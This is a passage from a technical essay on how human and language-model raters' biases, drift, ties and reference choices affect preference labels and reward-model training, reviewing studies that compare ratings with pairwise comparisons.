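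Further training can enlarge the effect. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, a reward lead of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(Δr / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a lead of 0.12 more than triples the odds.

Collecting more labels would not remove the bias if strain pushes everyone in the same direction. Raters who share an employer and a workload may also shift together. In the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less precise but does not change the size of the bias. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same raters would not reveal the bias either, because those labels would contain the same shift.

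These figures are all illustrative. The paper does not measure raters' states or changes in their labels. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it describes the direct evidence from preference ranking as limited.

The proposed audit would measure the emotional style of language models. It would use 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, with at least five responses to each. Software would then count features such as validating phrases and how early in the response they appear. The planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model.

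A positive result would show that the model's emotional style changed during training, but not that tired raters caused the change. Using Tulu makes the link to human raters even weaker, because another language model, GPT-4o, rated the new comparisons used in its preference training. The paper acknowledges that proving the cause would require rater-level data or a controlled experiment. A company with rater IDs, timestamps and a record of what each rater had read could check whether the preference for supportive responses rises with exposure. If it doesn't rise after controlling for topic and changes in the instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

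### What random order can and cannot fix

Giving each rater a separate random order is cheap, and it changes the kind of error that carry-over produces. Take the rater with contrast from the earlier example, and suppose the response of quality 4 follows either a strong or a weak one. If all raters see the same order and the strong response always comes first, every one of them scores the response 0.75 points too low. With separate random orders, each rater is equally likely to be 0.75 too low or 0.75 too high, and the errors begin to cancel:

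| Raters per response | Typical error of the average, same order for everyone | Typical error of the average, random order for each rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Random order does not correct a single score, which is still wrong by 0.75 points in one direction or the other. Giving each rater a different random order removes the bias they would otherwise share, but it makes them disagree more. Each rater in the Estonian dataset saw the texts in a different random order, and *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* suggests that this may explain part of the raters' disagreement.

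Many preference datasets have only one to three raters per response. A reward model trained by regression on these scores can still average out some of the noise because it learns from many similar responses. Pairs built from single scores are more vulnerable. If contrast with the previous response shifts each score by 0.75 points, a response of quality 4 scores 4.75 after a weak response, while one of quality 5 scores 4.25 after a strong response. A developer who pairs these scores will label the worse response as chosen.

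Shuffling doesn't change the mix of responses in a batch. If every rater sees mostly strong responses, an average one gets a low score in any order. Shuffling also doesn't remove drift. It gives each response the same chance of being rated late in the session, which is fair within a batch, but scores from a two-hour session may still be lower than scores from a twenty-minute one.

### Fixed standards and repeated items

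Written descriptions of the scale points give raters something to compare a response against other than the last few responses. "5: correct, but leaves out one thing the user asked for" is harder to reinterpret than "5: good". The cap on accuracy scores in OpenAI's summary guide was a rule of this kind. Descriptions should reduce carry-over most for errors that a rater can count. They help less with tone or style, where "slightly awkward" is itself a relative judgment. A tired rater may also stop consulting them.

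Repeated calibration items measure drift directly. The developer includes the same responses early and late in the session, then subtracts the early scores from the late ones to remove the effect of response quality. If each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change over n repeated responses has a standard error of √(2 / n). Eight repeats give a standard error of 0.5, so a drift of half a point would be hard to distinguish from random error. Detecting that drift in one rater with reasonable confidence takes about 32 repeats. Drift that all raters share is much easier to detect, because 15 raters with three repeats each provide 45 differences.

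Raters may recognise a repeated response and give it the same score from memory, which hides any drift in their scoring. A developer can space the repeats far apart or use different responses of known, similar quality. The calibration items also need to cover the full scale, since a rater might grow harsher on weak responses while still giving 7s to excellent ones.

With enough of these items, an analyst can replace the fixed severity in the many-facet Rasch model with severity(t), which changes over time. The simplest version makes severity(t) a straight line, with a starting value and a rate of change for each rater. A more flexible version estimates a separate severity for each block of the session and uses shrinkage to keep the estimates for neighbouring blocks close together, but it needs more data from each rater. An average OpenAI summary rater would have only about 42 evaluations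 in each of ten blocks, and few of those would cover summaries that anyone else had scored.

The model needs shared items or random assignment across time as well as across raters. Otherwise, if a developer replaces the language model halfway through the project and the average score rises, there is no way to tell whether the responses improved or the raters became more lenient. Even a good estimate of severity(t) captures only gradual change. The jump from a 3 to a 5 after a weak response happens between one item and the next, so capturing it would require a separate term for the preceding response.

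## The same responses, both rated and compared

A rater who gives two responses a 3 may still think one of them is better. A comparison records that preference and cancels the rater's offset. Researchers can test whether comparisons otherwise carry the same information as ratings by collecting both labels for the same responses. The two formats disagreed on most pairs in a 2023 experiment but correlated at 0.90 in a 2024 dataset. Much of the difference between these results comes from who gave the labels, when they gave them, and how the researchers treated ties and outliers.

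### Why 59% of the labels disagreed

In the 2023 experiment, Bansal and colleagues used pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Four people rated each response from 1 to 7 without seeing the other one in the pair. Four other people saw both responses and picked the better one or called them equal. For 500 pairs, the researchers combined three people's labels in each format and converted the ratings into a choice of the higher-rated response.

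| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agree in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6%, so they disagree on 59.4% of pairs. GPT-3.5, which labelled 42,000 pairs in both formats, disagreed with itself on 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.)

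Most disagreements between the two formats involve ties. In 45.0% of the pairs labeled by humans, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2%. For GPT-3.5, the figures are 49.1% and 8.9%.

Ties explain only part of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5, while chance would give 50%. Across all pairs, including ties, the two formats agreed about 41% of the time for people and 42% for GPT-3.5. That is not much better than the 33% and 38% expected from two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties and wins.

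Some of the ties also come from the method. In their worked examples, Bansal and colleagues round the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same for the main table, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both became 6, which erased a difference the raters had recorded. GPT-3.5 had no option to call a pair equal. The researchers asked it about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its choice changed, so its ties (47.1%) are choices that depended on the order.

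### How much comes from having different raters?

Thirteen people gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons, so the 59.4% includes ordinary disagreement between people. The experiment therefore cannot show that the formats disagree even when the same raters supply both labels, though *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence of that.

Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%, so ratings and comparisons agreed with each other about as well as people making comparisons agreed among themselves. Differences between raters could therefore account for most of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. The format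 may still have had some effect, because the table compares two groups of three, which should agree more often than one person and a group.

Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with different sets of three raters, and the result varied little (a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points). That does not address the problem, because different people still did the rating and the comparing.

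In another test, they asked people to rate both responses side by side, then turned these scores into choices. The choices disagreed with those from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as when people chose directly. The mismatch therefore occurs even when people rate the responses instead of choosing between them. It could come from seeing the responses together or from noise in the ratings, and a second round of separate ratings by new people would have shown which.

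In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 graduate students rate responses from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs, at different times and in a different order. Two students labeled each of the 720 pairs, which came from a public Anthropic dataset. A student's own two labels matched 60% of the time and favored opposite responses only 12% of the time. Weighted kappa between the formats was 0.50, compared with about 0.2 when calculated the same way for the human table above.

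A match of 60% still sounds low, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. But people also contradict themselves when they repeat the same task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. This figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small and the task was different, but the result suggests that a large part of the mismatch between formats comes from people's inconsistency.

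The effect of inconsistency on a correlation has a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of comparisons)

Dsouza and Kovatchev found a correlation of 0.55 between the difference in a rater's two scores and the strength of that rater's preference. Estimating the true correlation requires the reliability of each format, which is the correlation raters would get by doing the same task twice. If both reliabilities were 0.6, the true correlation would be 0.92 and the formats would measure nearly the same thing, but if both were 0.9, it would be 0.61 and they would measure rather different things. To settle the question, raters would have to repeat each format as well as switch between them.

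With language models, there is less reason to think the problem is only noise. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models score each answer separately, twice, and also compare the answers. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, GPT-5-Chat preferred the answer it had scored higher in 78% of pairs. When all the answers came from one model, the figure fell to 42%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, it fell from 69% to 33%. Yet Gemini's comparisons were more stable. It changed its verdict on 25% of the close pairs when the order was reversed, against 44% for GPT-5-Chat, so unstable choices cannot be the whole explanation. Ties probably contribute, because two equal scores count as a mismatch whenever the model picks a winner.

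### What raters notice when they see both responses

One of Bansal and colleagues' examples shows how real differences between the formats can arise. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words containing the word "peeling", with several other rules. Neither response contained a blank. The first was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges. The second was a rambling story that broke almost every rule and gave away its own answer.

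People who rated the responses separately checked them against the instructions and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second. One wrote that the second "manages to make a riddle out of it" and that the first was "kind of boring in comparison". Both responses had failed the main requirement, so it didn't help these raters choose between them, and they used other criteria.

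A plausible general explanation is that raters judge a response against the request when they rate it separately, but focus on whatever distinguishes the two responses when they compare them. The formats should then agree more often when one response is clearly better than when the two are close. The ratings fit this: among human-annotated pairs with a winner in the ratings, the average gap was 1.58 points when the comparison agreed and about 1.3 points when it did not. But random noise would produce the same pattern, since a small gap is easier to reverse by accident.

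### Each format favoured its own model

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format affects the trained model. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca then generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People judged the selected responses against a reference response from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating each one separately. The table shows the gain in win rate over a random Alpaca response, in percentage points.

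| How people judged | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared responses, while the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points when people rated them. With 553 instructions, chance alone can move a win rate by about 2 points, so the smaller lead means little, but the larger one is harder to dismiss.

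The pattern was more symmetrical when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the reward models used a different base model, RoBERTa. The ratings-trained model won 47.7% to 42.0% when responses were rated, and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when they were compared. Turning the ratings into pairs and training both reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss did not remove the effect, so the labels must have caused it, rather than the loss function.

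GPT-3.5 supplied all the training labels, so biases specific to it cannot explain why human judges also favoured the comparison-trained model. Perhaps both people and GPT-3.5 give more weight to certain qualities when they compare two responses. Developers who test a model in the format used to train it risk overestimating how good that format is.

### Rating first, then choosing

The 2024 dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, is much more reassuring. Raters saw a prompt with two responses and gave each response its HelpSteer2 scores, from 0 to 4. They then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3). They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equal, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. Most pairs had three to five raters. The researchers averaged the three preferences closest to one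 another and rounded to a whole number.

The final preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This is not comparable to the 0.55 that Dsouza and Kovatchev found for single raters, because Wang and colleagues averaged several raters after discarding outliers, which removes much of the noise.

Rating first probably raised the correlation too. A rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 has in effect already chosen, and picking the lower-rated one would look like a mistake. Errors in the scores also carry over, so if the rater missed a false claim while scoring, that response will have the same unfair advantage in the comparison a minute later. The scores aren't independent ratings either, because the rater could see both responses while scoring and may have chosen a 3 and a 4 just to record a preference.

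The two labels can therefore agree because they share a bias. For example, the response shown second got slightly higher scores and was chosen slightly more often. Having half the raters compare first and rate afterwards would show how much the order of the tasks matters.

The strength options also bring back part of the problem that comparisons are meant to solve. A rater's offset cancels, but the six options are still a rating scale. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale may say "slightly better" where someone else says "much better", and if a developer uses the strength labels in training, that habit will affect the model.

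### Do comparisons break ties?

About 27% of pairs in HelpSteer2 had equal helpfulness scores. In 45.5% of these, raters still showed what Wang and colleagues call a consistent preference for one response. The researchers take this as support for the idea that comparisons separate responses more finely than a five-point scale does.

The idea is reasonable, but this figure is weak evidence for it, because the method can turn random choices into a consistent preference. Suppose the raters see no difference and each picks at random between "Response 1 is slightly better" (−1) and "Response 2 is slightly better" (+1). With three raters, all three agree 25% of the time, and otherwise the average rounds to 0. With five raters, at least three always agree. The method keeps the three closest ratings and discards the other two, so the average is always −1 or +1.

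| Raters per pair | Chance that coin tosses produce a "consistent preference" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% |

If nearly all the tied pairs had three raters, 45.5% would be well above the level expected from coin tosses, but if many had four or five, it might not be above that level.

The guidelines told raters to prefer the shorter answer when two responses were otherwise tied, so some of the preferences may also reflect this rule rather than a judgment that one response was better. Raters who followed the rule would agree with one another even if they thought the responses equally good. An analyst could check how often the shorter response won in the equal-score pairs.

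Ties also remained in the data without a tie option, many of them as disagreements between raters. About 22% of pairs had a final preference of 0, typically because two raters leaned slightly one way and the third slightly the other. Wang and colleagues left these pairs out of training. On a rating scale, some of these pairs would have received two equal scores, which a regression model can use.

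### Why filtering raises agreement

Agreement between the raters rose sharply as Wang and colleagues cleaned the data:

| Data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All preferences | 0.489 |
| Three closest preferences per pair, without the 10% of pairs where these still differed by more than 2 | 0.843 |
| Also without pairs whose final preference was 0 | 0.878 |

They interpret the last figure as a sign of good reliability, but filtering out disagreement raises agreement even when the labels contain no information. With the three coin-tossing raters, for example, removing every pair with a final preference of 0 leaves only the pairs on which all three coins matched, so kappa rises to 1. The real raters were clearly not choosing at random, since they agreed moderately well before any filtering (0.489). The 0.878 after filtering adds little to that evidence.

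Filtering can strengthen a bias that most raters share. Suppose three of four raters like a confident answer and give it a +2, while the fourth notices that it is wrong and gives it a −3. The method drops the fourth rater as an outlier, and the pair enters the training data with the three remaining raters all favoring the wrong response.

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, each rater labelled the same pairs in both formats. Removing the items on which two raters differed by 3 or more points raised kappa between raters from 0.48 to 0.70 for ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. But the share of cases in which a rater's own rating and comparison matched rose only from 60% to 62%. If the filter had mainly removed unclear responses, raters should also have become more consistent with themselves. Most of the items that divided raters in one format did not divide them in the other, so the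 filter mostly removed disagreements that were specific to one format or due to chance.

Filtering can still help training. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with a wide spread, their best reward model's score on RewardBench fell from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using every rater's preference lowered it to 92.3%. Less noise made the labels easier to learn from. But RewardBench cannot detect a bias that the people and models who labelled it share with the raters.

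### Training on ratings, comparisons or both

HelpSteer2-Preference has both kinds of label for the same responses, so it allows a fair comparison of reward models. Plain Bradley–Terry training uses only which response won. The best version for comparisons alone also uses the strength of the preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m × log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A "much better" pair thus counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

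| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then the same ratings turned into pairs | 92.9% |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |
| Comparisons weighted by strength, then ratings | 92.2% |

Ratings and strength-weighted comparisons did about equally well, so the larger loss comes from discarding the strength. Training on comparisons showed no advantage, even though RewardBench consists of pairs and so might have favoured it, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

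The best results came from training on ratings first and comparisons second. In the control (the ratings-as-pairs row), a second stage of training on the old ratings gave no improvement, so the gain to 93.7% probably comes from something in the comparisons that the ratings lacked. The final step raised this to 94.1% without new labels, by moving the model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them.

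These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so chance alone can move a score by about half a point. Wang and colleagues also reported the best-scoring of several saved versions of each model. Removing 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark lowered the 93.7% score to 93.3%.

A separate experiment gives stronger support for collecting real comparisons. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train a language model directly on pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model judges responses with a correction for length, the model scored 40.4% when trained on real comparisons and 32.6% when trained on pairs made from the ratings. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored 52.8% and 47.7% respectively, both below its score of 55.7% before this training.

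### More consistent, but without a level

The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons are more consistent than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little difference, with two raters agreeing on 59% of comparisons and 54% of choices derived from ratings. Zhao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for comparisons when fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each expert rated the 50 paintings in one category from 1 to 5 and compared 612 pairs of them. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

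An expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings for each quality, which should produce a more precise ranking. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalised the number of judgments. Tied ratings may explain part of this advantage, since a five-point scale can sort 50 paintings into only five groups.

Comparisons were also more consistent when language models did the judging. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models agreed on the better of two responses 75% of the time when they scored each response separately, and 88% of the time when they compared each with a reference response. By the paper's estimate, it would take about seven separate scores per response to match the reliability of fewer than two comparisons.

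Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings, because comparisons could not show whether the best painting in a category deserved a 5 or a 3. They fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used the comparisons to order the rest. Scores from the two statistical methods they tried differed by an average of 0.16 points with the scale fixed this way and 0.28 without.

One of the two methods also keeps ties, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training discards. The Davidson model gives each possible outcome a weight and divides by the total:

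| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| A wins | e^r(A) |
| B wins | e^r(B) |
| Tie | t × e^((r(A) + r(B)) / 2) |

The constant t controls how often ties occur. If t is 1, two responses with equal rewards tie 33% of the time, and two responses whose rewards differ by 4 tie 12% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence, which training can use, that the two rewards are close.

But raters may also differ in how readily they call a tie. A rater who never calls a tie may see the same differences in quality as one who often does, but have a lower threshold for reporting them. With enough comparisons from each rater, an analyst could estimate a separate t for each and shrink the estimates, as PEBS does for offsets.

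## Comparison with a fixed reference response

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of responses, and ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs. Adding one fixed response, the reference, and comparing each of the ten only with it takes ten comparisons. The reference also seems to give all raters the same standard. It does remove one rater bias, but it can introduce another.

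### What the subtraction removes

Suppose one rater scores both a new response and the reference. In the simple rating model, without noise or rounding, the two scores are:

response's score = 4 + slope × (quality − 4) + offset

reference's score = 4 + slope × (reference quality − 4) + offset

Subtracting the second from the first gives the response's margin over the reference:

margin = slope × (quality − reference quality)

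Comparing a response with a fixed reference removes the rater's offset, so a lenient and a severe rater with the same slope report the same margin. The slope still affects how strong the reported preference is. For a response two units better than the reference, a rater with a slope of 1 reports a margin of 2, and one with a slope of 0.4 reports 0.8.

If raters only pick a winner, the slope instead affects how consistently they pick the better response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these margins mean that the first rater prefers the better response 88% of the time and the second 69%.

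Differences in slope can still put responses in the wrong order when different raters judge them. The first rater gives a margin of 1 to a response one unit better than the reference, while the second rater gives a margin of only 0.8 to a response two units better.

### A taste for the reference is a new offset

The derivation assumes that everyone sees the same quality in the reference. But suppose it is a short answer in bullet points, which some raters like and others dislike. Then:

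margin = slope × (quality − reference quality) − taste for the reference

A rater's opinion of the reference response affects every comparison the rater makes with it. A rater who likes the reference rates other responses lower, just as a severe rater would.

For example, suppose responses A and B from the first section have qualities 3 and 4, and the reference has quality 3. Both raters have a slope of 1, but one judges the reference to be a point worse than it is, and the other judges it to be a point better.

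| Rater | A's margin over the reference | B's margin over the reference | B's margin over A, compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the reference | 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 | 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Likes the reference | 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

If the first rater judges A and the second judges B, A beats the reference by one point and B only ties with it, so A looks better even though it is worse. If the raters swap, B leads A by three points instead of one. When either rater compares A and B directly, B wins by one point because the reference isn't involved. B also leads by one point if the same rater compares both responses with the reference, because that rater's taste shifts both margins equally.

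Raters also have personal tastes for A and B, and these affect every design. Suppose all slopes are 1, and let o be the variance of the raters' offsets, v the variance of their tastes for any one response, and e the variance of the random error in a score. The error in the estimated difference between A and B then has these variances:

| Design | Variance of the error |
|---|---|
| Two raters, one scoring A and the other B | 2o + 2v + 2e |
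| The same, but each also scores the reference and subtracts | 4v + 4e |
| One rater scores both A and B | 2v + 2e |

Subtracting a reference score therefore helps only if o is larger than v + e. Raj estimates the offset variance on PRISM at about 116 and the noise variance at about 552. Some of that noise is quality that the reward model misjudged, but unless misjudged quality makes up almost four fifths of the noise variance, subtracting a single reference score would make PRISM's scores less comparable. Asking raters to compare the response and the reference side by side may work better, if they judge the difference between two responses more precisely than they score each one separately.

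In most AI evaluations, the reference is a fixed model rather than a fixed text, so raters see a different reference response for each prompt. A rater's liking for that model's general style still adds a constant offset to their ratings, while their liking for particular answers varies from prompt to prompt and averages out. If the reference always appears first, a position effect adds another constant offset.

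The simplest way to keep a rater's opinion of the reference response from biasing comparisons is to have the same rater judge all the responses to a prompt. If that is impossible, assigning raters at random turns their differences of opinion about the reference into noise. An analyst can also estimate each rater's opinion of the reference as a severity in a many-facet Rasch model, but this requires the same overlap between raters as it does for ordinary scores.

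### People who score against reference texts

Studies of human raters have mostly used references to guide scores rather than to replace them. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), crowd workers scored three machine-written replies from 0 to 999, relative to a human-written reply set at 100. Requiring every rater to value the reference at 100 removes the offset by definition. But a rater who finds the reference dull may give 150 to a reply that someone who admires the reference would give 90. The researchers also investigated whether the number 100 itself causes anchoring.

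*Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) used five references instead of one. The 183 schoolchildren's texts explained to an alien what a school is. Two university students scored them against five sample texts worth 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, and twelve others compared the children's texts in pairs. The two methods gave highly consistent results, but the scores from the five-reference scale showed central tendency.

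References with known values should limit this habit, since the raters could see what a 70 and a 130 looked like. There were only two raters, so the result may be particular to them. Comparisons also spread texts out according to how reliably they win, so the two sets of scores need not have the same distribution.

Comparing each text with other randomly chosen texts avoids dependence on any one reference but takes more work. Bouwer and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 such assessments, in which each text needed about 12 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 17 for 0.80.

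### Which reference to choose

Comparisons give little information when the reference is much better or worse than the responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one choice gives about a response's quality is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the response's chance of beating the reference. The product is 0.25 when the two are equally good. When the response is three units better, p is 95% and the product falls to 0.045, less than a fifth as much.

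Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of reference matters. ("Anchor" in the title means a reference and is unrelated to anchoring.) The raters were five open-weight language models, which judged responses from 22 models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Each rater compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total.

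The researchers then ranked all the models using only the comparisons with one reference model, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the reference. They compared each ranking with the one from all pairs using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They also compared each ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses.

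| Rater | Best reference, tau with all-pairs ranking | Worst reference, tau with all-pairs ranking | Gap | Gap when checked against the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

For GPT-OSS 120B, the best reference put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order and the worst put 27. (The paper's appendix gives an even lower tau for this rater's worst reference, 0.66.)

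The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, made the worst reference, and weak models also did poorly. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so two thirds of the prompts could not be used to tell those models apart. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the worst of 11 references was the weak Falcon 40B, with a tau of 0.60, while two middling models reached 0.96.

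Most references did reasonably well. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, tau averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of only 0.04. The main risk is choosing an extreme model, as developers tend to do when they want a strong baseline.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that choosing a reference matters about as much as choosing a rater. The five raters' all-pairs rankings differed by up to 0.18 in their correlation with the human ranking, about the same as the smallest gap in the table's last column. But the comparison favours their conclusion, because the range across 22 references will usually be wider than the range across five raters.

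Even with the best reference, o3 Mini, 39% of cases were ties that could not separate the two models being compared. For each prompt and pair of models, the researchers checked whether the two models received different verdicts against the reference, on a five-level scale from clear loss to clear win. The verdicts differed in 61% of cases with o3 Mini and in 45% with o3.

Without the levels of strength, the comparison would separate fewer pairs of models. Suppose a rater gives only wins and losses and ranks the models consistently. Two models then get different verdicts only if one is better than the reference and the other is worse. That happens for about half of all pairs when the reference is in the middle of the ranking, and for fewer when it is anywhere else. Finer verdicts separate more pairs, but with several raters they also bring back differences in how the raters use the scale.

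Ties increase the number of prompts an evaluation needs. The table shows how many prompts give an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another.

| Better model's share of the untied prompts | Prompts needed without ties | With 39% ties | With 55% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is too few to separate close competitors by comparing each with a reference. For a 55% share and an average reference, that takes 1,143 prompts, or about 930 if the test uses the strength of each verdict.

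Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a reference where it can be avoided. With three models, comparing all pairs takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside reference. If there is a natural baseline, such as an existing method that a new one is meant to improve on, they advise developers to compare with that baseline and draw no conclusions about other pairs. To rank many models, developers should choose a reference of middling quality and report how often comparisons with it distinguish the other models. A trial with ten prompts and at least three models was enough to predict this rate with an average correlation above 0.86.

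A good reference becomes an extreme one once newer models all beat it, and the developer then has to replace it. The study also assumes that a model that beats the reference is better than one that loses to it, but language models' choices sometimes contradict this on single prompts. Because each ranking came from one rater, the experiment shows how much information a poor reference loses, but not what happens when raters with different tastes divide the labeling between them.

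### Two references and anchoring vignettes

One reference removes a rater's offset. Two references of different quality can remove the slope as well:

position = (response's score − lower reference's score) / (higher reference's score − lower reference's score)

A position of 0 means that the response is as good as the lower reference, and 1 means that it matches the higher one. Take the two raters from the first section, one lenient (slope 1, offset +1) and one severe and central (slope 0.4, offset −1), and let them score references of quality 2 and 6 without rounding:

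| Rater | Lower reference | Higher reference | Response B (quality 4) | B's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 | 7 | 5 | (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.5 |
| Severe and central | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3 | (3 − 2.2) / (3.8 − 2.2) = 0.5 |

The raters gave B a 5 and a 3, but both placed it halfway between the references.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) developed this idea for surveys. Respondents rate themselves on a scale, then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. (The name is again unrelated to anchoring bias.) Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in how respondents rate them reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

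One survey asked how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say). In the vignettes, Alison lacks clean water but supports a candidate who has promised to fix this and will probably win. Jane has such a candidate too but thinks voting is futile. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

The simplest correction replaces each person's answer with its position relative to their own ratings of the vignettes: 1 for below Moses, 2 for level with him, 3 for between Moses and Jane, and so on up to 7 for above Alison. Suppose two people both give themselves a 3. The first gives Moses a 2, Jane a 4 and Alison a 5, which puts the self-rating in category 3. The second gives them 1, 2 and 4, which puts it in category 5. By this measure the second person has more say, even though both gave themselves the same rating. The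 method doesn't require evenly spaced scale categories, so it can handle uneven thresholds as well as offsets and slopes.

King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002. Before correction, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans. Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses.

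The method assumes that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the people in the vignettes, and that everyone understands each vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error. The first assumption is easier to accept when raters score AI responses, because the references are also AI responses. The second fails if a rater's personal taste affects the score of a reference. If the lenient rater gives the lower reference an extra point for this reason, raising it to 4, B's position falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Using several references of similar quality would reduce the effect of such tastes.

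To save money, King and colleagues also built a statistical model that predicts people's thresholds from characteristics such as age or country, so only some respondents need to rate the vignettes. This would probably not work for AI labelling, where each rater would have to score the references, because Raj found that demographics explain very little of how raters use the scale.

### What is lost without the numbers

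Developers who distrust raters' numbers often keep only which response each rater scored higher. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proves, for one family of rating models, that turning ratings into a ranking always loses information when the scale has at least three levels, even if the ranking keeps ties.

Some of the lost information matters for training. Suppose two language models answer three prompts:

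| Prompt | Model X's score | Model Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 3.7 | 4.7 |

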